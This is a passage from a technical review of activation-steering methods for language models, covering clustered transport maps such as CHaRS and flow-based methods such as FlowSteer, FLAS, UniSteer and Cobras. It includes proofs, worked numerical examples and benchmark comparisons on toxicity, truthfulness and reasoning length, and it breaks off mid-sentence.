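Splitting the activations into clusters leaves even fewer for estimating each covariance matrix, so Abdullaev and colleagues assume that paired clusters have equal covariances. The Gaussian map Tᵢⱼ then reduces to adding the vector bⱼ − aᵢ, where aᵢ and bⱼ are the centres of the two clusters, found by k-means. The pairing of clusters now depends on the squared distance between their centres, and a simple measure of nearness replaces the probability Pr(i | h).

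The method as implemented is therefore a mixture of fixed vectors. It can move activations in different regions in different directions, but it does not match the spread or the correlations within a cluster. With one cluster on each side, it is the same as adding a fixed vector equal to the difference of means.

### Pairing the clusters and routing the activations

CHaRS does not use the cheapest plan but an entropic one, which minimizes

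Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² − ε H(P), with H(P) = −Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ.

The entropy H is larger when the plan spreads its mass over more pairs, so a larger ε gives a more spread-out plan with a higher transport cost. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds this plan quickly. It starts from a table with entries exp(−‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖²/ε), rescales the rows to sum to the source clusters' sizes, then rescales the columns to sum to the target clusters' sizes, and repeats until both conditions hold.

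A small ε gives a sharp plan, close to ordinary optimal transport, while a large ε gives a blurred one that sends every source cluster to all the target clusters in proportion to their sizes. The released code for toxicity uses four clusters on each side and sets ε to the median squared distance between centres. Makarov found that this plan spreads each source cluster over the equivalent of 3.2 to 3.8 of the four target clusters, so it is quite blurred.

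Each source cluster gets one displacement, from its centre to the average of its destinations:

Dᵢ = (1/pᵢ) Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − aᵢ.

If a transport plan splits a cluster's mass between two distant targets, the average destination falls between them, perhaps where there are few target activations. A blurred plan can therefore bring back the problem clustering was meant to solve.

To steer an activation h, the program measures its squared distance to every source centre and divides by M(h), the median of these distances. It then computes

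sᵢ(h) = exp(−‖h − aᵢ‖² / (τ M(h))),

wᵢ(h) = pᵢ sᵢ(h) / Σₗ pₗ sₗ(h),

h′ = h + α Σᵢ wᵢ(h) Dᵢ.

The weights wᵢ(h) add up to 1 and determine how much of each cluster's displacement the activation receives. Makarov calls this step routing. The routing width τ controls how strongly the weights favour nearby clusters, and the released code sets τ to 1.

### Toxicity and image style

Abdullaev and colleagues compared CHaRS with Linear-AcT, the per-coordinate map of Activation Transport, on 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Both methods edited many layers and fitted them one at a time, in order.

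| Model | Edit | Toxic, classifier | Toxic, model judge | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | None | 2.93% | 10.77% | 14.40 | 53.0% |
| | Linear-AcT | 0.67% | 4.60% | 14.62 | 51.8% |
| | CHaRS | 0.53% | 3.63% | 15.06 | 50.7% |
| Llama3-8B | None | 4.80% | 14.60% | 9.17 | 65.5% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.93% | 7.73% | 9.32 | 64.6% |
| | CHaRS | 1.23% | 4.80% | 9.85 | 64.5% |
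| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 3.43% | 10.27% | 10.13 | 74.3% |
| | Linear-AcT | 1.80% | 6.10% | 10.36 | 73.7% |
| | CHaRS | 1.03% | 4.97% | 10.61 | 73.4% |

CHaRS reduced toxicity more than Linear-AcT on all three models, although on Gemma the difference was within the variation between runs. It also did more damage on all three. On Llama3-8B, Wikipedia perplexity rose by 0.68 points with CHaRS and by 0.15 with Linear-AcT. A stronger edit of any kind would both lower toxicity and do more damage, and the study did not compare the two methods at equal toxicity. The toxicity test also did not include a plain mean shift, which had done as well as Linear-AcT on Gemma2-2B in earlier tests.

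A variant of CHaRS keeps only the main directions in which the cluster displacements differ from their average. With K clusters on each side, the displacements vary in at most 2K − 2 directions, so there are few to choose from. This variant scored about the same as CHaRS, with slightly lower toxicity as rated by the model judge and slightly lower MMLU accuracy on every model.

For images, Abdullaev and colleagues fitted CHaRS and Linear-AcT on 512 captions, with and without words describing a style, and steered the image model FLUX.1. CHaRS produced the cyberpunk style most reliably at a strength of 0.8, where the images were about as similar to their original captions as at lower strengths. Linear-AcT needed a higher strength, and the images then became less similar to their captions.

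People preferred the CHaRS images as well. In a study, 44 participants chose between one image from each method. They picked the CHaRS image as the better match to the style 54% of the time for cyberpunk and 79% for sketches, and as the better match to the caption 60% and 63% of the time. The caption results are evidence of faithfulness, but in one published example, the horses in a street scene turned into cars as the cyberpunk style grew stronger. Abdullaev and colleagues describe this as keeping the high-level meaning, because both are means of transport, but the caption specified horses.

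### The average displacement never changes

The transport plan has less influence than its role in the method suggests. Makarov proved that the average of the displacements Dᵢ, weighted by the cluster sizes pᵢ, equals the difference of means for any plan.

The proof takes a few lines. Multiplying Dᵢ by pᵢ cancels the fraction in its definition:

pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ bⱼ − pᵢaᵢ.

Now add this up over all source clusters. Every column of the plan must add up to the size qⱼ of its target cluster, so the first term becomes Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ. Averaging cluster centres by cluster size gives the mean of the whole set, so

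Σᵢ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ qⱼbⱼ − Σᵢ pᵢaᵢ = m₁ − m₀.

Suppose activations have a single coordinate. The source has 75% of its activations in a cluster centred at 0 and 25% in one centred at 8, so its mean is 2. The target has 75% centred at 2 and 25% centred at 14, so its mean is 5. The difference of means is 3.

The optimal plan sends the large source cluster to the large target cluster and the small source cluster to the small target cluster. The displacements are 2 and 6, and their weighted average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. A fully blurred plan sends both source clusters to the overall target mean of 5. The displacements are 5 and −3, so the small cluster moves backwards, but the weighted average is still 0.75 × 5 − 0.25 × 3 = 3.

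The plan only decides how to divide the same average movement among the clusters. How much of this division reaches a given activation depends on its routing weights:

Σᵢ wᵢ(h)Dᵢ = (m₁ − m₀) + Σᵢ (wᵢ(h) − pᵢ)Dᵢ.

If the routing weights equal the cluster sizes, the last sum is zero and the activation moves by exactly the fixed vector. So a clustered map can differ from fixed-vector steering only where its routing weights differ from the cluster sizes.

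### Why the released settings flatten the routing

When τ is large, every sᵢ(h) is close to 1 and the weights wᵢ(h) are close to the cluster sizes, whereas a small τ can let the nearest clusters dominate. The nearer half of the clusters have squared distances of at most M(h), so their sᵢ(h) lie between exp(−1/τ) and 1. Apart from the effect of cluster size, the weights of any two of these clusters can therefore differ by a factor of at most 2.7 at τ = 1, and at most about 22,000 at τ = 0.1.

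The distance from tokens to cluster centres also matters. The released code finds the clusters from averages over whole texts but then moves single tokens. Text averages are less spread out than tokens, so the centres lie close together. In Makarov's data, a typical token was 1.8 to 3.6 times as far from the mean of the toxic texts as the two most distant centres were from each other, so it was nearly the same distance from all the centres.

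In the example, an activation at 7 is close to the small source cluster at 8. Its squared distances to the two centres are 49 and 1. With only two centres, the code uses the smaller squared distance as the median. At τ = 1, practically all the weight goes to the small cluster, so the activation moves by 6 under the optimal transport plan.

If we add a second coordinate on which both centres are at 0 and the activation is at 30, the squared distances become 949 and 901, so s is only 5% larger for the small cluster than for the large one. The routing weights are 0.74 for the large cluster and 0.26 for the small one, almost the same as their sizes, and the activation moves by 3.04, compared with 3 for the fixed vector. Reducing τ to 0.1 raises the movement only to 3.45, so narrow routing cannot fully make up for centres that are too close together.

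Makarov measured the same flattening on Gemma-2-2B and on Granite-3.1-2B, an open model from IBM. With the released settings, the largest s for a typical token was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average movement differed from the difference of means by 0.7% to 2.7% of its length. Narrowing the routing from τ = 10 to τ = 0.1 increased the variation in movement between tokens by a factor of 71 to 90. Fitting on tokens instead of text averages increased this variation about fourfold, and changing the number of clusters or the sharpness of the plan had an even smaller effect.

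### Eight tests of equivalence

These measurements describe only the edit. To examine the text it produces, Makarov ran the released CHaRS code at many layers of both models and compared it with Mean-AcT, which adds the difference of means at the same places. Both methods used 2,000 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments, and the models continued 3,000 fairly toxic prompts.

A small experiment can miss a real difference between two methods, so finding no significant difference does not show that they are equivalent. Makarov therefore set margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity before the run, and counted the methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval for their relative difference lay inside the margin. The table shows CHaRS relative to Mean-AcT, with the interval in brackets.

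| Model | Strength λ | Toxicity | Perplexity of generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.5 | −1.6% (−5.0 to +1.9) | −0.1% (−0.6 to +0.4) |
| | 1 | −0.8% (−5.6 to +3.9) | −0.3% (−0.9 to +0.3) |
| Granite-3.1-2B | 0.5 | +3.1% (−0.1 to +6.3) | −0.2% (−0.9 to +0.4) |
| | 1 | +1.2% (−3.1 to +5.7) | +0.2% (−0.6 to +0.9) |

All eight intervals lie within the margins. When Makarov steered only the middle layer, at a strength of 2, the CHaRS map and the plain vector produced identical continuations for about half the prompts.

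The toxicity margin is narrow enough to be informative, since it is half of the 21% advantage over Linear-AcT in the original results for Gemma. But the tests do not cover Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the original advantages were larger. The runs may also differ from the original ones in other ways. Steering every layer of Gemma raised its perplexity on human-written text 3 to 17 times as much as earlier studies reported, perhaps because Makarov used web text instead of Wikipedia.

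The equivalence also holds only for maps fitted on text averages. When Makarov kept the same settings but fitted on last-token activations, and steered one layer of Granite at a strength of 3, toxicity was 34% lower with CHaRS than with the corresponding fixed vector.

### A clustered map that does differ

The identity also suggests how to build a map that can differ from a fixed vector. Makarov fitted one, called the selective map, on single tokens, with up to 16 from each comment and about 30,000 for each set. It uses 32 clusters on each side, a sharp plan and a narrow routing width of 0.1. Makarov compared it with a difference of means fitted on the same tokens, steering only the middle layer.

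At a strength of 1, the selective map and the fixed vector left about the same amount of toxicity. At 2, the selective map left 16% less on Gemma and 29% less on Granite. At 3, it left 37% to 39% less on Gemma and 51% to 61% less on Granite, depending on the random starting points of the clustering. These last percentages are relative to the small amount of toxicity left by the fixed vector, which at strength 3 removed 85% of Gemma's toxicity and 76% of Granite's. In the main run on Granite, the number of clearly toxic continuations fell from 128 to 30 out of 3,000.

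At equal strength, the selective map produced somewhat less fluent text than the fixed vector, with 17% higher perplexity on Granite at a strength of 3. To compare the two at equal toxicity, Makarov ran the fixed vector at strengths up to 6 and estimated its perplexity at the strength where it left as much toxicity as the selective map. That strength was about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite. At equal toxicity, the selective map's perplexity was 7.2% lower on Gemma and 12.5% lower on Granite.

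The table shows several clustered maps at a strength of 3, each relative to a fixed vector fitted on the same kind of activations. A negative number means the clustered map did better.

| Map | Gemma, toxicity at equal strength | Gemma, perplexity at equal toxicity | Granite, toxicity at equal strength | Granite, perplexity at equal toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released CHaRS settings | +2% | −1.4% | +1% | −0.3% |
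| Selective, 32 clusters | −39% | −7.2% | −61% | −12.5% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −31% | −2.9% | −18% | +1.9% |
| Nearly constant | −30% | −2.0% | −29% | −7.5% |

This is one of the few comparisons at equal effect in the steering literature, and it favours a map that treats tokens differently. However, the advantage appears only under strong steering, which also raises perplexity on ordinary prompts. At a strength of 3, the increase was 23% to 37% with every map Makarov tried, including the fixed vector.

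### What the gain may come from

The nearly constant map in the last row makes the result harder to interpret. Makarov built it from the same clusters and the same sharp plan, but with wide routing (τ = 10) and without the cluster sizes pᵢ in the routing weights. Every cluster therefore gets nearly the same weight. In the two-cluster example, every activation would move by about (2 + 6)/2 = 4 instead of 3.

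The nearly constant map is close to adding a single fixed vector, but that vector differs from the difference of means. On both models, the map moved activations 4% to 10% further along the difference of means and also slightly perpendicular to it. It left about 30% less toxicity than the ordinary fixed vector at a strength of 3, so on Gemma a better-chosen constant direction could account for most of the selective map's gain. The two maps did not differ significantly in toxicity on Gemma, although the selective map was more fluent at equal toxicity. On Granite, the selective map left clearly less toxicity but was not significantly more fluent than the nearly constant map.

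Neither comparison isolates the benefit of treating tokens differently, because the maps differ both in routing width and in the use of cluster sizes. Testing a single vector equal to the selective map's average push would help, but Makarov did not do this. Makarov also did not test simpler ways to pair the clusters, such as sending each toxic cluster to the nearest harmless one, so the gain may not depend on optimal transport.

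The contents of the clusters also do not fit the original motivation for CHaRS very well. Most of the largest token clusters contained function words and other common words, while those with the longest displacements contained profanity, slurs and strings of repeated characters. The clustering therefore grouped tokens mostly by their role in a sentence, not by the type of abuse in the comment. The selective map pushed function words and punctuation 11% to 17% less along the difference of means than the fixed vector did, and words typical of toxic comments 1% to 6% more. It also gave each token its own sideways push, about 0.3 to 0.4 times as long as the difference of means.

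The choice of classifier also matters, because the main one was trained on the same collection of comments that Makarov used to fit the maps, so the maps may remove what it detects. Two classifiers trained on other data confirmed the advantage on Granite. On Gemma at a strength of 3, a classifier of offensive tweets confirmed a much smaller advantage of 9%. A classifier trained on ToxiGen, a dataset of implicit hate speech, gave an advantage of 21%, but this was not statistically significant.

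Narrow routing requires a sharp plan. Setting ε to the median squared distance, as in the released code, blurs the plan, and at a strength of 3 the selective map's continuations collapsed into repeated fragments or drifted off topic. About 90% of the four-word sequences in a continuation were distinct under the fixed vector, compared with 53% on Gemma and 63% on Granite under the blurred plan. Perplexity only partly reflected this damage, as can happen with repetitive text. On Gemma, it fell from 7.0 to 6.5 between strengths 2 and 3 even though the text got worse.

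The two-cluster example suggests a reason for the collapse. Under the blurred plan, the displacements of 5 and −3 send both clusters to the same point, which erases the difference between them along with the toxicity. With 32 clusters that largely reflect the roles of words, such an edit could erase much of what the later layers need to build a sentence. Makarov found that the sideways push was about twice as long under the blurred plan, but did not test whether this caused the collapse.

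### Tests on other behaviours

*Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared CHaRS with a difference of means on six behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). A system prompt discouraged each behaviour, and the score was the probability the steered model gave to the multiple-choice answer showing that behaviour. The researchers tuned both methods' settings, including the number of clusters and the routing width, on 50 questions per behaviour and tested the methods on 50 others.

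On Gemma-2-9B, CHaRS averaged 84.4% across six behaviours, compared with 80.5% for the fixed vector. The whole lead comes from corrigibility, where CHaRS scored 96% and the fixed vector 71%. On the other five behaviours, the fixed vector averaged slightly higher, at 82.4% to 82.0%. On Mistral-7B, CHaRS averaged 65.8% and the fixed vector 66.3%. General ability was similar, with CHaRS 0.7 points ahead on Gemma and 0.6 points behind on Mistral.

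The same study introduces a method that uses individual examples instead of clusters. By default, every target activation attracts the activation being steered and every source activation repels it, with a force that depends on distance. The method adds up these forces and moves the activation a fixed distance in the resulting direction. Replacing the distance-based similarity measure with a dot product makes the direction the same for every activation, and that direction is the difference of means. With the similarity measure chosen separately for each behaviour, the method scored 81.3% on Mistral, 15 points above the fixed vector, and preserved more general ability. On Gemma, it scored 83.9% but preserved less general ability than the fixed vector (56.5% compared with 59.0%). The value of making the direction depend on the activation seems to vary a good deal between models.

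*IDEEA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids flat routing by choosing one direction for each activation instead of mixing several. It works on attention heads, as ITI does. For each head, it divides the examples with and without the behaviour into two to six clusters each, then pairs the clusters one to one so that the resulting directions agree as closely as possible. One version of the method then uses the nearest cluster's direction, while the other uses the direction best aligned with the activation.

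IDEEA doesn't weight the clusters by size, so the average of its directions equals the difference of means only if the clusters are equally large or their differences happen to cancel. As with Makarov's nearly constant map, a gain over the fixed vector could therefore come partly from a different average direction.

Wang and colleagues tested six models on open-ended TruthfulQA questions. They scored each model by multiplying the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model could not do well by declining to answer. Compared with the unedited model, the score rose by an average of 34% when the method chose the best-aligned direction, 28% when it chose the direction of the nearest cluster, and 16% with ITI's fixed vectors.

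On Llama2-7B, the gain came entirely from informativeness. The best-aligned version raised the share of informative answers from 63% to 85%, while the share of truthful answers stayed almost unchanged at 93%. With ITI, 31% of answers were variations on "I have no comment", compared with 8% for the best-aligned version. But a fixed vector added to the residual stream at a single layer scored 0.757, close to the best-aligned version's 0.785. Much of IDEEA's lead over ITI on this model may therefore depend on where the edit is made.

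For toxicity, Wang and colleagues fitted the directions on pairs of safe and unsafe responses and tested Llama3-8B on the TET prompts. A model judge rated 74% of the unedited model's answers safe, compared with 79% for ITI and 85% for the nearest-cluster version. The best-aligned version did no better than ITI, so the rule for choosing a direction matters as much as having several.

### Running the maps on compressed models

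Many deployed models are quantized, meaning their weights are stored with fewer bits. Quantization shifts the activations, and a clustered map has more parts that this shift could disrupt than a fixed vector does. Makarov tested 8-bit (INT8) and 4-bit (NF4) weights.

When Makarov refitted maps with wide routing on the 4-bit models, their average push changed by 11% to 13%, as did the difference of means. This is expected from the identity, because the average push of such a map stays close to the difference of means. At a strength of 3, the selective map still left 29% to 46% less toxicity than the fixed vector on the quantized Gemma and 56% to 60% less on the quantized Granite.

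Users may not need to refit the map for each compressed model. On the 4-bit models, a selective map fitted at full precision did not leave significantly more toxicity than a refitted one, and the confidence intervals limit any increase to 14% of the toxicity that remains with the fixed vector. Compression can matter more without steering, since 4-bit weights alone made the unedited Granite 12% more toxic.

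## Learned flows: moving each activation along its own path

A learned flow uses a neural network to compute a direction for any activation, whereas a clustered map can only mix the few displacements it stores. Steering moves the activation in several short steps, and the network recomputes the direction after each one.

### From pairs of activations to a velocity

Most of these methods use flow matching, a technique from image generation. Training draws an activation x₀ from the source set, an activation x₁ from the target set and a time t between 0 and 1. It then takes the point

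xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

on the straight line between them. A point that travels along this line from time 0 to time 1 has the constant velocity x₁ − x₀. The network v sees only xₜ and t, and training adjusts it to predict that velocity by minimizing

L = E‖v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀)‖².

Many lines can pass through the same point at the same time, and the network cannot know which pair it is looking at. The prediction with the lowest squared error is the average velocity of those lines:

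v(x, t) = E[x₁ − x₀ | xₜ = x].

To steer an activation h, the program starts from h at time 0 and repeats

h ← h + (1/N) v(h, k/N), for k = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

After N steps, the result replaces the original activation. If v is exact and the steps are small enough, the source activations end up with the target distribution, including its correlations and shape.

The flow's velocity at each point is the average of x₁ − x₀ over the pairs whose lines pass through that point, so its direction depends on the activation. If the network had to give the same output for every input, its best choice would be the average over all pairs, which is the difference of means. In the earlier one-dimensional Gaussian example, the source has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target has mean 3 and standard deviation 0.5. With random pairing, a source value of 2 starts with a velocity of 1 and ends at 4, while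 a source value of −2 starts with a velocity of 5 and ends at 2. Adding the difference of means as a fixed vector would move both values by 3.

### Matching a distribution without the least movement

In that example, the flow gives the same result as the optimal transport map. This is always true for continuous distributions in one dimension. There is only one velocity at each point and time, so two paths cannot cross and the values keep their order.

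With more than one coordinate, activations can move around one another, so a flow can match the target exactly without minimizing the average squared movement. Suppose both distributions are Gaussians with mean zero, with covariance diag(4, 1) for the source and [20 8; 8 5] for the target. With random pairing, an exact flow multiplies each activation by [2 2; 0.5 2]. The optimal transport map multiplies it by about [2.20 0.77; 0.77 1.63]. Both produce the target covariance, but the average squared movement is 10 for the flow and 9.12 for the optimal map. For example, the source point (0, 1) moves to (2, 2) under the flow and to (0.77, 1.63) under the optimal map.

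Better pairing can bring a learned flow closer to the optimal transport map. FlowSteer, the main method below, uses optimal transport to pair the source and target activations within each training batch. But a batch holds only 32 pairs, so each activation is matched within a small sample, and the flow only approximates the optimal map.

### Shorter reasoning with FlowSteer

*TruthFlow* (2025) used flow matching to make models more truthful, and raised truthfulness scores on TruthfulQA by an average of 7% over the unedited models. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026) used it in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* to shorten the reasoning that some models write before answering, which often includes needless rechecking.

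The source and target sets come from each model's reasoning on 1,000 to 3,600 mathematics problems, split into steps at the paragraph breaks. Keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" identify steps where the model reflected or changed its approach. The source set contains the activations at the ends of these steps, and the target set contains those at the ends of steps that carry the solution forward.

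The comparison method, SEAL, adds a difference of means computed from the same activations. Both methods edit one layer at every paragraph break, so the form of the edit is nearly the only difference between them. The table gives average accuracy and answer length over four mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark. The Fréchet distance is the squared Wasserstein distance between two Gaussians, one with the mean and covariance of the edited activations and the other with those of the target activations.

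| Model | Edit | Fréchet distance to target | Accuracy | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | None | 8,227 | 44.2% | 6,936 |
| | Fixed vector (SEAL) | 4,640 | 56.5% | 5,341 |
| | FlowSteer, no guidance | – | 52.3% | 5,615 |
| | FlowSteer | 690 | 58.0% | 5,083 |
| R1-7B | None | 22,785 | 68.5% | 5,327 |
| | Fixed vector (SEAL) | 17,158 | 73.1% | 4,605 |
| | FlowSteer, no guidance | – | 71.5% | 4,444 |
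| | FlowSteer | 4,701 | 74.5% | 4,181 |
| QwQ-32B | None | 67,647 | 81.4% | 5,446 |
| | Fixed vector (SEAL) | 44,988 | 82.4% | 5,072 |
| | FlowSteer, no guidance | – | 83.5% | 4,927 |
| | FlowSteer | 5,658 | 87.1% | 4,922 |

FlowSteer brought the activations much closer to the target distribution than SEAL's fixed vector, which left 56% to 75% of the distance. If SEAL closed the whole gap between the means, the remaining distance comes from differences in spread and correlation.

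However, an affine map that matches covariance would reduce the Fréchet distance to zero on the data used to fit it, so a low distance is not evidence that a flow is better. Li and colleagues did not test an affine map, and they measured the distances on the same problem set that supplied the training data. On the smallest model, maximum mean discrepancy, which also responds to differences in shape, fell from 565 to 386 with the fixed vector and to 98 with FlowSteer.

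FlowSteer's advantage over the fixed vector was smaller in behaviour than in distribution match. On the two R1 models, the vector closed less than half of the distance between the distributions but achieved 89% and 77% of FlowSteer's improvement in accuracy. FlowSteer's lead was largest on QwQ-32B, at 4.7 points, but nearly all of it came from two small competition benchmarks. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, FlowSteer scored 76.7% and the vector 60.0%, a difference of five problems in a single run. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the vector scored higher, with 92.8% to FlowSteer's 91.0%.

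The evidence on answer length is somewhat stronger. Li and colleagues compared FlowSteer with the most accurate competing method on each model and benchmark, and kept the 12 cases where accuracy differed by less than 5 points. FlowSteer used fewer tokens in 10 of them (p ≈ 0.03). But on the coding benchmark, its answers were at most 1.2% shorter than SEAL's, and its accuracy was 0.5 to 1.2 points higher. FlowSteer's advantage over a fixed vector therefore shrank outside mathematics, the subject of its training data.

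### How much of FlowSteer is the flow

Plain flow matching failed on these activations. A few coordinates take extremely large values, which dominate the squared error and can send the steered activations towards infinity. Li and colleagues therefore normalized each coordinate by its median and interquartile range, and replaced the squared error with the Huber loss, which grows more slowly for large errors. Without either change, accuracy on R1-1.5B fell below 2% on every benchmark.

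They normalized the source and target sets separately. If steering ends by restoring the target's scale, the normalization alone shifts and rescales every coordinate, much as Linear-AcT does. The network may then have to learn only the differences that this per-coordinate map doesn't remove.

A further problem is that the source and target sets overlap. Pairing nearby activations produces many short lines, so the network predicts almost no movement in some regions, and activations that start there stay put. To push them out, FlowSteer adds a guidance term that points towards higher probability under the target and lower probability under the source:

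g(x) = Σ₁⁻¹(m₁ − x) − Σ₀⁻¹(m₀ − x).

It treats both distributions as Gaussians and ignores correlations, so Σ₀ and Σ₁ are diagonal. With ĝ as g scaled to length 1 and η as the guidance strength, the velocity becomes

v − (v · ĝ)ĝ + ηg.

The subtraction removes all of the network's movement along g, so the formula alone determines movement in that direction. If the source and target have equal variances, g is Σ⁻¹(m₁ − m₀), the same vector for every activation. If the variances differ, each coordinate of g is a straight-line function of the same coordinate of x. Much of the steering may therefore come from means and standard deviations alone.

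The results without guidance support this reading. The flow alone was less accurate than SEAL's fixed vector on both R1 models. It was more accurate on QwQ-32B, and it produced shorter answers on two of the three models. A test of guidance without the network would show what the flow adds, but Li and colleagues did not run one.

### Steering from a description of the concept

FlowSteer needs a new network for each behaviour. *Beyond Steering Vector* introduces flow-based activation steering (FLAS), which trains one network for all concepts and gives it a written description c of the concept to add. The network's velocity v(h, t, c) also depends on the activations of earlier tokens.

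FLAS uses the stepwise movement of flow matching but not its loss. During training, it steers the language model in three steps and adjusts the network so that the model gives a high probability to example text showing the concept. It has no source set and does not require the steered activations to match a target distribution. The total integration time T sets the steering strength, and training varies T between 0.5 and 2 so that the network remains usable at different strengths.

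The table shows AxBench scores, from 0 to 2, for concepts that appeared in training. ReFT-r1 trains a separate low-rank edit for each concept, and HyperSteer uses a large network to turn a description into one vector.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Linear-AcT, one layer | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| Linear-AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | 0.630 |
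| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.185 |

On concepts absent from training, FLAS scored 1.015 and 1.113, compared with 0.762 and 1.091 for prompting. FLAS used T = 2 throughout, while the strengths of the difference of means and Linear-AcT were tuned for each concept. These results are good evidence of controllability.

The shape of the path explains only part of the gap between FLAS and the simpler edits, because their training also differed. Linear-AcT used 72 pairs of examples per concept, while FLAS learned from about 16,000 concepts and trained directly on text. FLAS keeps most of its lead over Linear-AcT even with a single step, which reduces it to one learned displacement per token. In that form it scored 0.837 on new concepts with Gemma-2-2B. Three steps raised the score to 1.015, and ten steps raised it only to 1.020.

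Scores also vary between studies. The difference of means scored higher on Gemma-2-9B in the tests by Xenos and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, which each used their own concepts and settings.

*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also takes a written description, and uses flow matching to turn random noise into activations that fit it. To edit an existing activation, it runs the flow part of the way back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the wanted behaviour. If the two descriptions were the same, the activation would return to where it started, apart from numerical error. The edit should therefore change mainly what differs between the descriptions, which makes this a promising way to keep edits faithful.

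The table compares UniSteer with CAA and with LoReFT, which trains a low-rank edit for each task. The persona score, from 0 to 100, measures how strongly answers show an evil, sycophantic or hallucinating character. The TruthfulQA score is the percentage of answers that are both truthful and informative.

| Model | Edit | Persona | TruthfulQA | AxBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 19.4 | 64.0 | 0.00 |
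| | CAA | 67.3 | 65.3 | 0.04 |
| | LoReFT | 20.8 | 70.1 | 0.42 |
| | UniSteer | 72.0 | 68.0 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 5.1 | 85.9 | 0.00 |
| | CAA | 80.7 | 81.5 | 0.11 |
| | LoReFT | 42.8 | 84.0 | 0.60 |
| | UniSteer | 81.8 | 90.8 | 0.68 |

UniSteer clearly outperformed CAA on the fine-grained concepts of AxBench, but its lead on personas was small for these two models. The persona score leaves out answers that score 40 or less out of 100 for coherence, so producing many such answers does not lower a method's score. Shi and colleagues did not compare UniSteer with AcT or test its effect on mathematics, long texts or conversations.

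The best strength setting for UniSteer is also hard to predict. A guidance scale controls how strongly the description affects the flow, and Shi and colleagues tuned both this scale and the number of steps for each model and benchmark. They searched scales from 5 to 25 for TruthfulQA and from 50 to 70 for AxBench.

A single description can state all of a prompt's requirements, but UniSteer improved compliance with such prompts only slightly. On prompts with up to ten constraints, Qwen2.5-7B met every automatically checked constraint 13.1% of the time with UniSteer, 10.4% without steering, and 10.0% with CAA. On prompts with up to five constraints, it scored 21.5% both with UniSteer and without steering.

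### A bridge on a sphere

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Cobras; Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained network with a calculation over stored examples. It starts from the Schrödinger bridge, which is the random motion closest to pure diffusion among all those that carry the source distribution to the target. Activations at a given layer have fairly similar lengths, so Cobras treats them as points on a sphere, changes only their direction and then restores the original length.

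Cobras first uses the Sinkhorn algorithm to fit an entropic transport plan between the source and target examples. At each step, it computes

v(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) logₓ(yᵢ) − Σⱼ uⱼ(x) logₓ(zⱼ),

where yᵢ are the target examples, zⱼ are the source examples, and logₓ(y) is the arrow from x towards y along the surface of the sphere. The weights w and u each add up to 1 and depend on the distance from x and on the transport plan. The activation moves towards the target examples and away from the source examples, usually in ten steps.

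The strength depends on the angle between the activation and the difference of means. It includes the factor 1/(1 + exp(2κ cos)), where cos is their cosine similarity. At the default κ of 20, this factor is 0.98 for a cosine of −0.1 and 0.02 for a cosine of 0.1, so Cobras hardly changes an activation that already points toward the difference of means.

The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative. It includes ODESteer, a 2026 method that moves activations in small steps to raise a nonlinear classifier's estimate that they belong to the target set.

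| Edit | Falcon-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.1 | 36.9 | 43.0 | 64.8 |
| CAA | 37.9 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 67.7 |
| MiMiC | 32.9 | 41.6 | 52.8 | 62.5 |
| Linear-AcT | 40.0 | 42.7 | 51.0 | 67.0 |
| ODESteer | 32.1 | 65.2 | 62.5 | 69.2 |
| Cobras | 40.3 | 66.4 | 68.1 | 69.7 |

Cobras had the highest average on every model, but its lead over the next method exceeded the variation between runs only on Llama. The two distribution-matching maps, MiMiC and Linear-AcT, mostly did worse than CAA. Differences in tuning may partly explain this, because Dalili and colleagues chose the best of several strengths for methods with a comparable setting and kept the published settings for the others.

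Cobras lowered Llama's average toxicity score from 0.218 to 0.107, compared with 0.152 for CAA and 0.199 for Linear-AcT. The perplexity of the generated text was 18.6 without steering, 20.1 with Cobras, 19.6 with CAA and 18.5 with Linear-AcT. The methods that reduced toxicity more also produced less fluent text, and these results do not compare the methods at the same level of toxicity.

The transport plan itself contributed little. Giving every example in each set equal weight lowered the TruthfulQA score on Llama only from 63.6% to 62.9%, within the variation between runs. In flat space, the arrow from x to y is y − x, so equal weights would make v(x) exactly m₁ − m₀ for every activation. On the sphere the direction still varies, but the result suggests that a direction close to the difference of means produces most of the gain. Removing the cosine-based factor lowered the score much further,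 to 34.3%, or to 50.4% with the steps shortened to compensate.

### Leaving unfamiliar prompts alone

The Cobras results in the table come from ungated steering, which badly damages the model's performance on other tasks. On Llama, it reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 48.7% to 1.3%. Dalili and colleagues therefore added a support gate, which weakens steering on prompts unlike the examples.

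The gate scores the activation at the last prompt token by its closeness to both example sets. It then finds the share r of reference prompts that are closer to the examples than the new prompt is. The steering strength is multiplied by

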